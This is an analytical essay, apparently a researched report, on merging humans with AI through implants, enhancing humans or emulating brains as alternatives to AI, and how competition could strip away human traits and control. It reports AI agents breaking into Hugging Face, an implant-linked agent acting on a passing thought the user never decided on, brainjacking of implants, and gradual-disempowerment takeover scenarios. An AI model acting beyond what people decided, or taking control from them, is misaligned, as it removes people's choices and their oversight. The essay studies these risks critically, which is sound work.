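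Chalmers thought it entirely possible that AI not based on human brains would come first. He also thought it was probably unrealistic to deter people from building it. If it did come first, something other than merging would have to keep humans in control for years. Supporters of merging would then need to explain why people couldn't keep using whatever had worked.

Advocates of merging reply that the methods that keep the first AGI under control might fail against a superintelligence ten years later, and that the AGI could help to build good brain implants in the meantime. This is coherent, and it makes merging the second stage of a plan whose first stage is ordinary alignment. The first stage would have to work very well, because an AI would be helping to design devices that go into people's heads.

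### Whether people need an implant at all

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that healthy people could get most of the benefits of an implant from a computer outside the body, without risking infection or bleeding in the brain. The eye already sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, and a large part of the cortex specialises in interpreting them. Bostrom thought the limit on human intelligence is how quickly the brain extracts meaning from information, so a faster supply wouldn't help much.

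Musk usually replies that the problem is slow human output. In Dubai he contrasted computers that communicate at a trillion bits a second with people, who manage about 10, according to ITPro's *Elon Musk*. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) argues similarly from history that technology becomes more useful each time people gain a more direct way to express what they intend. The mouse is one example. But a more direct way to express intentions helps only if people already have intentions they haven't been able to express.

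Bashkansky suggests how an interface might do better than that. She imagines a morning in 2027 when she wears a band around her head and reviews an AI agent's work. The labels on a chart confuse her. Conduit's model turns this vague thought into an instruction, using patterns in language and in the things she tends to say, and sends it automatically. Later, while making coffee, she thinks briefly of a lunch with a job candidate, and the agent decides to update a chart for it.

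This would be more than a faster keyboard, so Bostrom's argument doesn't fully cover it. But she never decided to have the second chart updated. The software guessed from a passing thought what she might want and acted on the guess. This is convenient for a chart, but most people would want a moment to decide before sending a bank transfer or an angry email. Much of the time saved comes from removing that moment, so the technology makes people faster partly by taking decisions away from them.

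Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested in *Human Compatible* (2019) that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake. He would rather correct that mistake by building AI systems that defer to people.

Musk largely agreed about the mistake. In 2015 he told Wait But Why that people shouldn't build superintelligence, but two years later he had concluded that his warnings were having no effect. Altman also wrote that progress probably can't be stopped. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that serious limits would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion, and predicts that merging with machines will help humanity stay in control. If superintelligence is coming anyway, people still have to decide how to respond, even if building it is a mistake.

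This reply would be more convincing from people who were not building AI. When the head of an AI company says that nobody can stop building it, he is partly predicting his own behaviour. Altman also wrote that the world needs to coordinate on the merge and that this takes time. If governments could organise safe brain links for billions of people, they could probably also restrain the few companies that can build the most powerful AI.

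Implants might spread without coordination, as phones did. The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix told the TED 2026 conference that people would hold out until their colleagues had implants and then give in, according to the Center for Genetics and Society (2026). That would solve the problem of getting enough people to adopt them, but people would be getting implants because they felt they had to, which fits poorly with a plan to preserve their control.

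### Who else could use the link

Even if an implant made its owner more capable, other people could use it too. According to Kommersant's *Киборги уже существуют*, Musk joked in 2019 that the implant would connect to a phone much like a Bluetooth device, and that users would have to watch for app store updates to avoid driver problems.

Updates can help users, as Neuralink's first recipient found after some of his electrodes came loose. But whoever can send an update can also change how the device interprets its user's thoughts or which suggestions it offers first. The man in the speech trial gets his implant from one of Musk's companies and his AI from another. If millions of people had the same arrangement, the billions of independent human-AI pairs Musk describes would share a supplier, which might have more control over them than they had over each other.

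The maker can also collect data. "Silicon Telepathy", in the *London Review of Books*, doubted that any company would hold back, and compared asking a technology firm not to collect data to asking a person not to breathe. Brain data can reveal things that people did not mean to share. In 2012 Ivan Martinovic and colleagues put cheap gaming headsets on volunteers and showed them pictures of things such as bank cards and digits. Because the brain responds differently to something it recognises, the recordings reduced the researchers' uncertainty about private facts, including the digits of a PIN, by roughly 15 to 40 percent compared with guessing. That would rarely be enough to break into a bank account, but an implant picks up a much clearer signal than a headset.

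Hackers could do more with devices that act on the world or on the brain. Someone who took over a speech implant could send messages in the user's name or speak in a synthetic copy of the user's voice. In 2016 Laurie Pycroft and colleagues used the term "brainjacking" for unauthorised control of implants that stimulate the brain, and warned that attackers might cause pain, interfere with movement or alter behaviour. Nobody appears to have done this to a patient, but hardly anyone has had a reason to try yet. An implant that a finance minister used for thinking would attract far more capable attackers.

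People can also lose the use of an implant when its maker runs short of money. Second Sight sold retinal implants that gave more than 350 blind people some artificial vision. When it ran short of money, it abandoned the product and left users with implants that nobody would repair. Rita Leggett, who had severe epilepsy, had an experimental brain implant that warned her of seizures, and she came to feel that she and the device had become one. When its maker ran out of money, she tried to keep the implant but had to have it removed, which she described as losing part of herself. Her implant only gave warnings. A person who had done half her thinking with an AI for ten years would have even more to lose, and could hardly refuse if the company raised its price.

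The cost of implants matters to the argument because it affects which humans would stay in control. If the device and the operation together cost $10,000, which would be cheap for brain surgery, implants for a billion people would cost $10 trillion and still leave out most of the world. Musk says that everyone who wants an implant could have one, and Merge Labs wants its technology to be accessible to anyone, but neither Neuralink nor Merge Labs has shown how it would pay for this. Olson reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to delay having children until Neuralink or something like it can boost the children's intelligence. If only rich people like Wang could afford implants, merging might keep a few humans in control of both AI and everyone else.

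### The law on neural data

Governments have started to regulate brain data, though mostly to protect privacy. In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It recommends that governments protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, require explicit consent, and guard against manipulation. It also advises against using the technology on children except for medical reasons, and against employers using it to monitor workers' productivity. The recommendation isn't binding, so its effect depends on what governments write into their own laws.

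Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information it yields. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company, to delete data that one of its headsets had collected from a former senator. The European Union's general data protection law covers brain recordings that relate to an identifiable person. The United States has no federal law specifically on neural data, but Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut had passed protections by the end of 2025. These protections vary widely. Colorado's, for example, covers neural data only when a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone.

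Security rules come mainly from medical regulation. Since 2023, American makers of connected medical devices have had to show regulators how they will find and fix security flaws. A surgical implant would fall under these rules, but a headband for talking to an AI might not if its maker sold it as a consumer product.

Most of these laws concern information that leaves the brain. A person who thinks with an AI would also need protection from manipulation through the AI, such as an update that makes its suggestions more persuasive. UNESCO's warnings about manipulation come closest to this, but they are not enforceable. The person would also need a right to continued service if the maker loses interest in the product.

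## Enhanced people or brain emulations as an alternative to AI

Merging would commit people to keeping pace with AI systems that improve every few months. Some writers who fear AI think people would fall behind with or without implants, and would rather delay AI. They would use the time to make humans more intelligent or to run emulated humans on computers, and leave those people to solve alignment or do the work that AI would have done. This is much less demanding than merging because those people wouldn't need to outthink a superintelligence, provided that everyone else holds off from building one.

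### From Vinge to a halt on AI

In 1993 Vinge expected amplifying human intelligence to be easier than building AI because, in humans, "the hardest development problems have already been solved". He thought someone with a PhD and a good computer could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. Most of the projects he proposed were modest, such as letting human-computer teams into chess tournaments. Five years later, Kasparov and Topalov played each other with computer assistance in León.

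Vinge did not want to hold AI back, though, because he thought automation offered such large economic and military advantages that a ban would only ensure that someone else developed it first. He had also hoped to find that amplifying humans was clearly safer, but ended up unsure. One of his reviewers warned that amplification would create a "rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind designed from scratch might be kinder than an improved human one.

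Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, give priority to halting AI research in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that humans will lose control by default if anyone builds superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). On the book's website, in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they call trying to keep up with AI doomed. They still want humanity to augment people, because smarter people might find a way out, but not as a substitute for stopping AI research.

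### What embryo selection and gene editing could add

Couples who use IVF can already pay a company to score their embryos for intelligence. The score adds up thousands of small genetic differences, with weights estimated from studies of hundreds of thousands of people. If the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos have a standard deviation of s points, picking the best of n embryos gains on average

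gain = s × E(n)

Here E(n) is how far, on average, the highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the mean, in standard deviations. It is 1.54 for ten embryos, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand, so each additional embryo helps less as the number grows.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, assume that predicted IQ varies among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which would require scientists to predict the genetic differences very well. The best of ten embryos would then score 11.5 points above the average. Existing genetic scores predict IQ much less well. Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, put the average gain at about 2.5 points. *The Guardian* reported in 2024 that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, was promising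 a gain of more than six points from choosing among ten embryos. Many couples never get ten usable embryos, and the chosen one may not lead to a birth.

An average gain of six IQ points would be respectable for a whole country. If the distribution kept its shape, more than three times as many people would score above 145. The gain would have very little effect if it were limited to a few early customers. Among 3,000 children of average parents, about 14 would score above 145 instead of four, and some of the 14 would no doubt choose careers other than alignment research.

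Repeated selection could produce larger gains. Laboratories would grow eggs and sperm from the cells of the highest-scoring embryos, combine them and select again, without anyone being born between rounds. Shulman and Bostrom put the upper limit for five rounds at 65 IQ points. Biologists have bred healthy mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but no one has done this with people. A score based on ordinary people may also predict poorly that far outside the usual range.

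Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly. In 2014 Cornelius Rietveld and colleagues found that even the strongest common variants they could confirm added only about 0.3 IQ points per copy. At that rate, a gain of 20 points would take 67 correct edits in one embryo. The real number would be higher, since most variants have weaker effects and many of those in polygenic scores are only located near the gene that affects IQ. So far, doctors have used gene editing to correct single faults in patients. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced the first babies from edited embryos in 2018, went to prison for it.

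None of this would be quick. A child born in 2028 will turn 20 in 2048, and may be closer to 30 before contributing anything original to a hard technical field. Enhancing adults would avoid the wait, but gene edits would have to reach billions of neurons in a brain that has already developed. New neurons could also be added, but a commenter on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* noted that badly connected neurons are a worse problem than too few, and that regrowth after an injury sometimes does harm.

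### The case for emulating people first

If engineers emulated a fifty-year-old safety researcher whom colleagues had trusted for decades, they would have a fair idea of what she wanted, which nobody has with a newly trained AI. They could also run many copies and set them all to work on alignment. Anna Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, argued that a world with emulations would not be stable but might help people to build safe AI.

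The number of trusted workers this would provide depends on how many chips are available. The 2026 forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the cost of running one emulation at about $40,000 an hour. Since an emulation could run at up to five times human speed, the equivalent of an hour of human work would cost at least $8,000, or 40 times as much as a senior professional. One percent of the AI chips expected by the end of 2027 could run about 50 emulations, and all of them could run about 5,000. The approach looks hopeless while AI companies are bidding for the same chips, but less so during a halt on AI, when many of the chips would have few other uses.

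Supporters also expect emulation to arrive gradually, giving society time to adjust. Whether it does depends on which of Sandberg's four requirements is met last: enough computing power, a project that can afford it, a way to scan a brain, or enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. If computing power comes last, the first emulations will be slow and rare, but if neuroscience comes last, computers will already be powerful enough for large numbers of emulations to appear within months. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) therefore concluded in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, while computers were slower.

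By 2026 that advantage had mostly disappeared, because the chips were further along than the neuroscience. On the forum post's figures, the world's AI chips could run about 2,000 emulations at the end of that year. If the stock then doubled every two years, it could run about two million by 2046. A long halt on AI would therefore make emulations arrive more abruptly, unless it also limited chip production.

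Eckersley and Sandberg also thought the danger depended on computer security. If owners can protect their machines, emulation is comparatively safe, and open research makes it safer. If thieves can easily take over computers, emulation could destabilise relations between countries, and openness might increase the danger. They tentatively favoured openness. The break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents in July 2026 is a reason to be less confident in that view, especially as anyone who stole an emulation would be kidnapping a person and could make copies of them.

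### Partial brain models and brain-inspired AI

Research on brain emulation might produce a new kind of AI before it produces an emulated person. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, also a 2026 forum post, argues that scientists will understand parts of the brain long before they can copy all of it. For example, they might learn how a patch of cortex picks up new ideas while knowing little about what makes people care for each other. AI companies could take the useful part, enlarge it and train it for their own purposes. The post concludes that emulation research does harm until it fully succeeds, and that most projects will stall partway.

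The post also rejects the shortcut of training a neural network to fill the gap where engineers can't measure how a brain works. It is much easier to find a component that works than the one humans have, so the result might behave like the original person for half a minute and then gradually turn into something else, with human abilities but no particular reason to have human values.

Supporters of emulation reply that copying a brain doesn't require understanding it. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, a workshop summary, reports that Randal Koene and Sandberg reached roughly this conclusion and did not expect the research to help AI much. A commenter on the harmfulness post similarly argued that a complete scan of a brain might teach researchers little about intelligence, since they can read every number inside a language model and still have no theory of its intelligence.

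Another commenter thought that copying without understanding was hopeless in practice, since even the fastest modern computer can't simulate the chips of the 1972 video game Pong, transistor by transistor, in real time. The critics' arguments seem stronger. The main thing emulation lacks is the rules by which neurons learn, which are also what an AI company would most like to have. Still, the post on the AI transition estimates that a modest emulation project, costing $100 million, would bring AGI forward by only about a day.

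Some brain research might even help alignment. The same commenter distinguishes the cortex, which does the learning, from the older regions behind innate drives such as loneliness and compassion. The older regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and laboratories characterise about ten a year, so the work would take centuries at the current rate. A wiring map could show researchers which groups to study first. The original poster was sceptical, replying that anyone aiming at a whole-brain emulation would also have to map the cortex.

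### Whether an emulated person would stay trustworthy

The trusted researcher's record covers only her life in a body, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives reasons to doubt that it would carry over to an emulation. Slightly wrong learning rules in the emulation could leave her "effectively drunk or insane", and making her much more intelligent would be a far bigger change. Even a perfect copy could duplicate herself and rewrite her own mind, which no human has ever been able to do. Her conduct as a head of department is weak evidence of how she would handle that.

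Engineers could try each change to an emulated person on one copy and let an unedited copy decide whether she still agreed with the result. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a similar hierarchy, in which a larger number of less enhanced copies supervise the more enhanced ones. This supervision would probably catch a change that made her cruel, but it might miss a subtle one, because the unedited copy would have to judge reasoning she couldn't follow. Humans already have this problem with AI. Copies also share blind spots. If the original trusts a dishonest colleague, her copies will too, so it would be wiser to copy fifty different people than to make fifty copies of one.

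A third commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* worried less that emulations would go mad than that they would remain human. The commenter argued that people who could amplify themselves would soon be far more powerful than everyone else, and that powerful humans have rarely treated the powerless well. Vinge's reviewer made much the same complaint in 1993. The post itself, however, accepts that a faithful emulation would be worth the risk, given how dangerous it expects AI to be, but objects to the research needed to produce one.

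### The second transition

Bostrom raised a different objection in *Superintelligence* (2014). Emulated people would not remove the danger of AI, because somebody could still build it later. Humanity would have to survive the arrival of emulations and then the arrival of AI. If r1 is the risk of catastrophe in the first transition and r2 the risk in the second, the total is

risk = 1 − (1 − r1)(1 − r2)

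Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to AI carries a 30 percent risk and moving to emulations carries a 10 percent risk. Developing emulations first is then safer only if emulated people can bring the later risk from AI below 22 percent. If moving to emulations carries a 25 percent risk instead, they have to bring the AI risk below 7 percent.

An attempt at brain emulation could produce brain-inspired AI instead, which Bostrom thought might be an especially unsafe kind of AI. This possibility makes the target harder to reach. Suppose the attempt has an even chance of producing brain-inspired AI, which carries a 40 percent risk, and the move to emulations carries a 10 percent risk. Emulated people would then have to get the later risk below 11 percent.

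Brain emulations might manage to build AI safely. They could think faster than biological humans, and governments would already have had some practice at dealing with minds that run on computers. Emulations might also decide never to build AI, though they would then have to stop everyone else from building it.

The same calculation applies to children from selected embryos. A generation that scores six points higher poses little risk of catastrophe, so r1 is close to zero, but the benefit may also be small. One of the commenters expected enhanced people to do better work both on alignment and on making AI more powerful, which would leave everyone in roughly the same position.

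### How long AI would have to wait

All these plans depend on what arrives first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* assumes that a global halt on AI has the same chance of collapsing every month. A halt that lasts L years on average then has a probability of e^(−t/L) of lasting at least t years. The table applies this formula to three plans, assuming the halt lasts ten years on average.

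| Plan | Length of halt needed | Chance that the halt lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection, until the first children are 20 | About 22 years from 2026 | 11% |
| Emulation by the late 2040s, Schons's optimistic date | About 22 years from 2026 | 11% |
| Emulation with the help of the first AGI | About a year, starting when AGI arrives | 90% |

A halt would have to last about 32 years on average to have an even chance of lasting 22. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt under which nobody could own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. A single emulation needs about 20,000 chips, so inspectors would have to license some very large computers and make sure their owners weren't training AI on them.

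The plan in the last row looks far easier. The post allows 3 to 12 months to work out how neurons learn, since each batch grown in a dish takes 1 to 3 months to mature. It then allows 2 to 4 months to test the method on a mouse and about the same to scan a person. But governments would have to stop AI just when it had become most valuable. Alignment would also already have to work well, as it would for implants designed by an AGI.

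The post gives a 1 percent chance that both emulations would be useful and the world would agree to a halt. It estimates that spending $100 million now would bring emulation forward by about nine days and cut the risk of existential catastrophe by about three in a million. These are rough guesses, made with help from an AI model, but the spending is clearly a poor bet unless a halt is much more likely than the post assumes.

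The best-known call for a slower pace in 2026 came in September from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Altman agreed, and Musk posted "Dario is right", although both had defended merging by arguing that nobody could stop AI. None of these three steps specifies how long a delay would last. OpenAI's pause in part of its training that summer lasted two weeks, according to Axios. Even a full year would help the biological routes very little, since an embryo implanted on the first day would be a baby of about three months at the end. Later in September, President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

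## How competition could remove human traits and human control

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought of sentient robots as science fiction until 1998, when he heard Ray Kurzweil tell the philosopher John Searle that people were going to become robots or fuse with them. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) accepted that intelligent machines might arrive by about 2030, but treated the forecasts of Kurzweil and Moravec as a warning. He feared that people would come to depend on the machines and then lose out to them, and he didn't expect people to save themselves by merging with the machines.

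Bill Joy was most troubled by a passage that Kurzweil had quoted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. It came from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Kaczynski argued that machines could gain power without seizing it or being handed it. People would let machines make one decision after another because the results were better. Eventually society would be too complex for people to run without the machines, and "turning them off would amount to suicide". Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

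Joy also quoted Moravec, who compared people with the marsupials of South America. Moravec wrote that nearly all of them died out within a few thousand years of a land bridge letting in competitors from the north. He argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would likewise bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people couldn't afford to live. Later fossil studies weaken the comparison, since they suggest that many of the marsupial-like predators had died out before their northern rivals arrived. Opossums also spread north and now live in Canada. But the argument about prices doesn't depend on the comparison. Moravec thought governments could tax the robots and keep people in comfort, perhaps for a long time.

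When Joy raised this with the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. He was probably right, but the dependence Kaczynski described would also grow gradually, and people who were used to it would have little reason to object.

### Selection among copied minds

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Nick Bostrom explained how people who had become software could still lose what they value about being human. Humour, play and friendship presumably lasted because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, or at least did little harm. They might not help an uploaded mind. If a mind that never plays gets more work done, it can buy more hardware and run more copies of itself, and those copies won't play either. Bostrom thought the most successful minds might eventually do nothing but dull, intense work, and might not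 even be conscious.

Animals also evolve through inherited differences, but only as fast as useful mutations arise and their young grow up. Software minds could delete a trait on purpose, and their copies would be adults from the start.

Suppose that 99 percent of minds love to play, and that this costs them 1 percent of their copies in each round of copying. After n rounds, the number of playful minds for every unplayful one is

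R(n) = 99 × 0.99^n

The two groups are equal when R(n) = 1, which takes about 457 rounds, or would take more than 11,000 years with human generations of 25 years. The table shows how this time changes with the size of the trait's disadvantage and the speed of copying.

| Copies lost per round | Rounds until half the minds have the trait | At one round a year | At one round a day |
|---|---|---|---|
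| 0.1% | 4,593 | About 4,600 years | 12.6 years |
| 1% | 457 | 457 years | 15 months |
| 10% | 44 | 44 years | 6 weeks |

Being common does little to protect a trait. If only one mind in a million lacked the love of play at the start, minds without it would take about 1,375 rounds to become half the population, three times as long. At one round a day, that is still under four years.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that play makes people less productive. Someone who rests and sees friends may well do better work over a career than someone who only works. However, copying minds changes which traits are useful, because a copy that exists for an hour to check one contract has no career over which rest and friendship could improve its work.

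### Hanson's emulation economy

A few willing people would be enough to start this kind of competition. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagined an uploaded contract lawyer who thinks a copy's life would be worth living as long as the copy could earn a modest income. She makes another copy whenever wages are above that level, borrowing money for its hardware if necessary. Even if most lawyers found this repellent, wages would fall to the lowest amount that she or someone like her would accept. Many other lawyers would lose their jobs, and her copies would make up a large share of the profession.

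Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, worked this out for a whole society of emulations, which he calls ems. He gave Gizmodo a formula for their wages:

wage = cost of running the hardware + (cost of training ÷ number of trained copies) + incentive

The incentive is the extra pay needed to get two productive ems (brain emulations) to compete for the job. Training becomes cheap when a million copies share the cost, so the wage depends largely on the cost of hardware. Hanson expects nearly all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once about 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs and engineers have found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds.

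Hardware is still far too expensive for this. The cost, estimated earlier at $40,000 an hour (20,000 chips at $2 each), would have to halve about 11 times to reach $20, which would take 22 years at one halving every two years. That date is uncertain because the cost estimate is rough. Costs would probably keep falling after that, and three more halvings would bring an hour of work down to $2.50, enough to cover an em's hardware but not a person's living costs in a rich country.

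Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 or so most productive "clans", each made up of emulations ("ems") copied from one person. Ems might work 12 hours of a subjective day. Short-lived copies that start work in the morning and end or retire by evening would do most of the work, at a half to a third of the usual cost. He thinks most ems would be glad to exist and would spend their free time in beautiful virtual worlds without hunger or pain. He expects biological humans to live comfortably on the margins.

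Hanson's ems keep many familiar habits, such as marriage and religion, partly because he assumes that engineers could make only limited changes to a copied brain. Econlib (2016) asked why employers wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. This is a good objection, because employers who can choose among billions of people could remove most leisure from the workforce without editing anyone's brain.

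Hanson also assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. As of late 2026 this looks unlikely, since most forecasts put AGI before the first human emulation. His argument about wages would still apply, because a company can copy an AI system as easily as an em. But the workers who displaced people would not be descended from people.

### Groups of copies that act as one

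Competition could also remove the wish to go on living. Shulman (2010) pointed out in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that an employer could gain a lot from workers who don't mind deletion. The employer saves an emulation when she is rested and focused, starts a copy from that file for each short task, and deletes the copy afterwards, so she is at her best for every task. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times over on tasks that take less than an hour.

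The method works best with people who accept it. Someone who shares Parfit's view of survival might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening, because another copy will carry on with the same memories and plans. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. Shulman used the term "superorganism" for a group of copies whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. If wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a small advantage would let such groups outbid emulations that want to survive.

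Superorganisms could also keep their values from changing. Copies normally become different as they have different experiences, but a group that restarts its members from the same file every day would prevent this. A government could staff an army or police force with millions of officers who all had the same loyalties and never came to doubt them.

A society like this might be more willing to go to war. Shulman imagined a country that could destroy its enemy by striking first, but would lose 90 percent of its own inhabitants in the retaliation. People who cared about their own survival would see a 90 percent chance of death. A superorganism might accept the losses, because it could rebuild the hardware and restart the lost members from files.

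These pressures also apply to minds that were never human. In an Oxford talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) applied the argument to intelligent software in general. AI agents already start from identical files and end when a task is done, and nobody has to persuade them to accept this.

### Institutions that no longer need people

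People might lose control in a similar way even without emulations or disobedient AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people to function. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 percent of GDP, so firms need people both to produce goods and to buy them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and officials sometimes refuse to carry out orders.

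If AI systems did the work that people do now, people would lose much of their influence over government even if they kept the vote. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A basic income could replace lost wages, but people would then rely on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes.

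The process could also speed itself up. Firms and students would stop investing in skills they expected AI to take over, making people less useful sooner. Companies that profited from automation could use the money to lobby against limits on it. In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but have little say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, they can no longer afford food or land. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) ends its account of gradual loss of control with the same outcome.

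One reason to doubt this is that governments already spend heavily on people they don't need, such as pensioners. But pensioners have working children who expect to grow old themselves, and they would lose those allies if nobody worked. Norway is a better counterexample because it has stayed a healthy democracy on a great deal of oil money, though it was a democracy before it found the oil and still taxes and employs its citizens. Good institutions might therefore survive for some time after people stop being useful, but no country has yet run with hardly any need for its people.

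*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind and points out that they all assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. That assumption needs defending, because mass unemployment could cause a slump or a revolt that stops investment in AI. Kulveit and colleagues, however, expect AI surveillance to make protest less effective. If they are right, the outcome might depend on whether people revolt before governments automate the police.

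### Whether enhanced people would still be needed

Even with the fast brain link that Elon Musk hoped would solve what he called the usefulness problem, a worker is worth only what she adds to the AI, from an employer's point of view. Suppose an AI alone does $100 of work an hour, and an accountant with an implant does $101 of work with the same AI. Nobody would pay her more than a dollar an hour. If she sometimes overruled the AI when it was right, as people in experiments do, the employer would be better off without her.

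Economists would reply that people can find work even if machines are better at everything, because AI companies have a limited number of chips and would use them where they earn most, leaving other jobs to people. This is correct, but those jobs might not pay enough to live on. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that technological progress might keep wages steady or even raise them for a while. In the long run, it calls a fall below subsistence highly plausible, because nobody can produce more land, and energy would also be limited.

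Uploaded people would have to pay for chips instead of food and housing. At 20,000 chips each, they couldn't compete with an AI that did the same job on a hundred. An upload could cut her costs by removing parts of herself that the job didn't require, such as her sense of smell or her memories of school. Anyone who hopes to stay useful by merging therefore faces a dilemma, because most of the changes that would make her competitive with AI would also make her more like it.

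### Whether people could refuse enhancement

Competition could push people to get implants even if nobody forced them to. Suppose two equally good lawyers compete for a $100,000 bonus, and a $20,000 implant guarantees that its user beats a rival without one. If both lawyers have implants or neither does, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows the first lawyer's average gain.

| | Her rival refuses | Her rival gets an implant |
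|---|---|---|
| She refuses | $50,000 | $0 |
| She gets an implant | $80,000 | $30,000 |

Each lawyer does better with the implant whatever the other does, so both get one and end up with $30,000 each, when they could have had $50,000 each if both had refused. A law that banned employers from requiring implants wouldn't help, since their employer never asked for them. A ban on the implants would help the lawyers but might hurt their clients, if enhanced lawyers did better work.

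People can refuse enhancement more easily as a group. About 400,000 Amish people live in North America without much of the technology their neighbours use. Their numbers double roughly every 20 years because they have large families, so competition doesn't always favour people who adopt new machines. But the Amish can buy land and sell to outsiders, and in 1972 the US Supreme Court let them take their children out of school after the eighth grade. In Hanson's economy, land might cost far more than a farmer could pay, and customers might have no use for farm produce. The Amish also have little influence on how the rest of the country develops, and people who refused enhancement might likewise keep their way of life but lose control of the future.

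### Coordination and law

Joy wanted humanity to give up the most dangerous technologies, a policy he called relinquishment. His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, which led to an international ban in 1972. The precedent is less encouraging than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. Joy did recognise that commercial technologies would be harder to inspect than military ones.

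Bostrom proposed changing what competition rewards. In the earlier example, a subsidy worth 1 percent of copies per round would cancel the disadvantage of playfulness and keep playful minds at 99 percent of all minds. But everyone would have to take part. If 1 percent of minds lived in a country that had neither playful minds nor the subsidy, that country would grow faster and contain half of all minds after the same 457 rounds. Bostrom concluded that under some conditions only a global policy could work.

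Hanson agrees that strong global coordination could limit copying, but says it would require a lot of surveillance. Shulman thought superorganisms could provide this. Two countries that distrusted each other could send out joint teams of inspectors, each including copies loyal to one side. Regularly restarting the inspectors from saved files would stop them from taking secrets home. Shulman warned that a government with this ability could also create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". The inspectors would also arrive too late to prevent any selection that happened before emulations were cheap.

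Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue to fund people's participation in important work. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs a firm, the more the firm gains by evading it, and countries that do without AI may fall behind those that use it.

Some historical evidence counts against this pessimism. Rich countries banned child labour, which deprived factories of cheap workers, and still became much richer. But the children went to school and became more productive adults, so the ban also helped states that needed skilled workers. A rule that kept people in jobs AI could do better would have no such benefit, so it would last only as long as voters were willing to pay for it.

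### Owning capital

People who can't earn wages might live on what they own. Hanson expected uploads to increase total wealth so much that everyone could gain by accepting them, or at worst by taxing them. He later estimated that an economy of uploads might double every few weeks, so even a small investment could make a person very rich.

It probably wouldn't keep her in control. Suppose humans start with 99 percent of all wealth. They spend some of their returns, so their investments double every month, while ems reinvest everything and double their wealth every three weeks. After two years, humans would be about 17 million times richer, but their share would have fallen to about 6 percent. Kulveit and colleagues cite a parallel from Beren Millidge, who noted that England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position.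 Many of the aristocrats stayed rich for generations, so the example mainly shows a loss of control.

Property also protects only people who own it. The World Inequality Report 2022 found that the poorer half of the population owned about 2 percent of the world's wealth. Governments could help far more people by giving everyone shares in AI companies before wages fell. But these shareholders would still need courts and police to protect their shares, and they would have less to offer in return than they do now.

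### Slow copying and stable values

Copying may be slower than one round a day. If the number of minds can grow only as fast as the supply of chips, and the supply doubles every two years, then 457 doublings would take 914 years, which would give people plenty of time to notice and respond. At Hanson's pace of about one doubling every three weeks, the same 457 doublings would take about 26 years. But selection doesn't require growth. A firm with a fixed number of chips could decide every morning which mind to run on them, and it could replace all the playful ones in a day.

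Minds could also protect their values by having an unedited copy check every change. Copies of an upload would then stay as playful as she was, but they would still lose 1 percent per round to rivals who never played.

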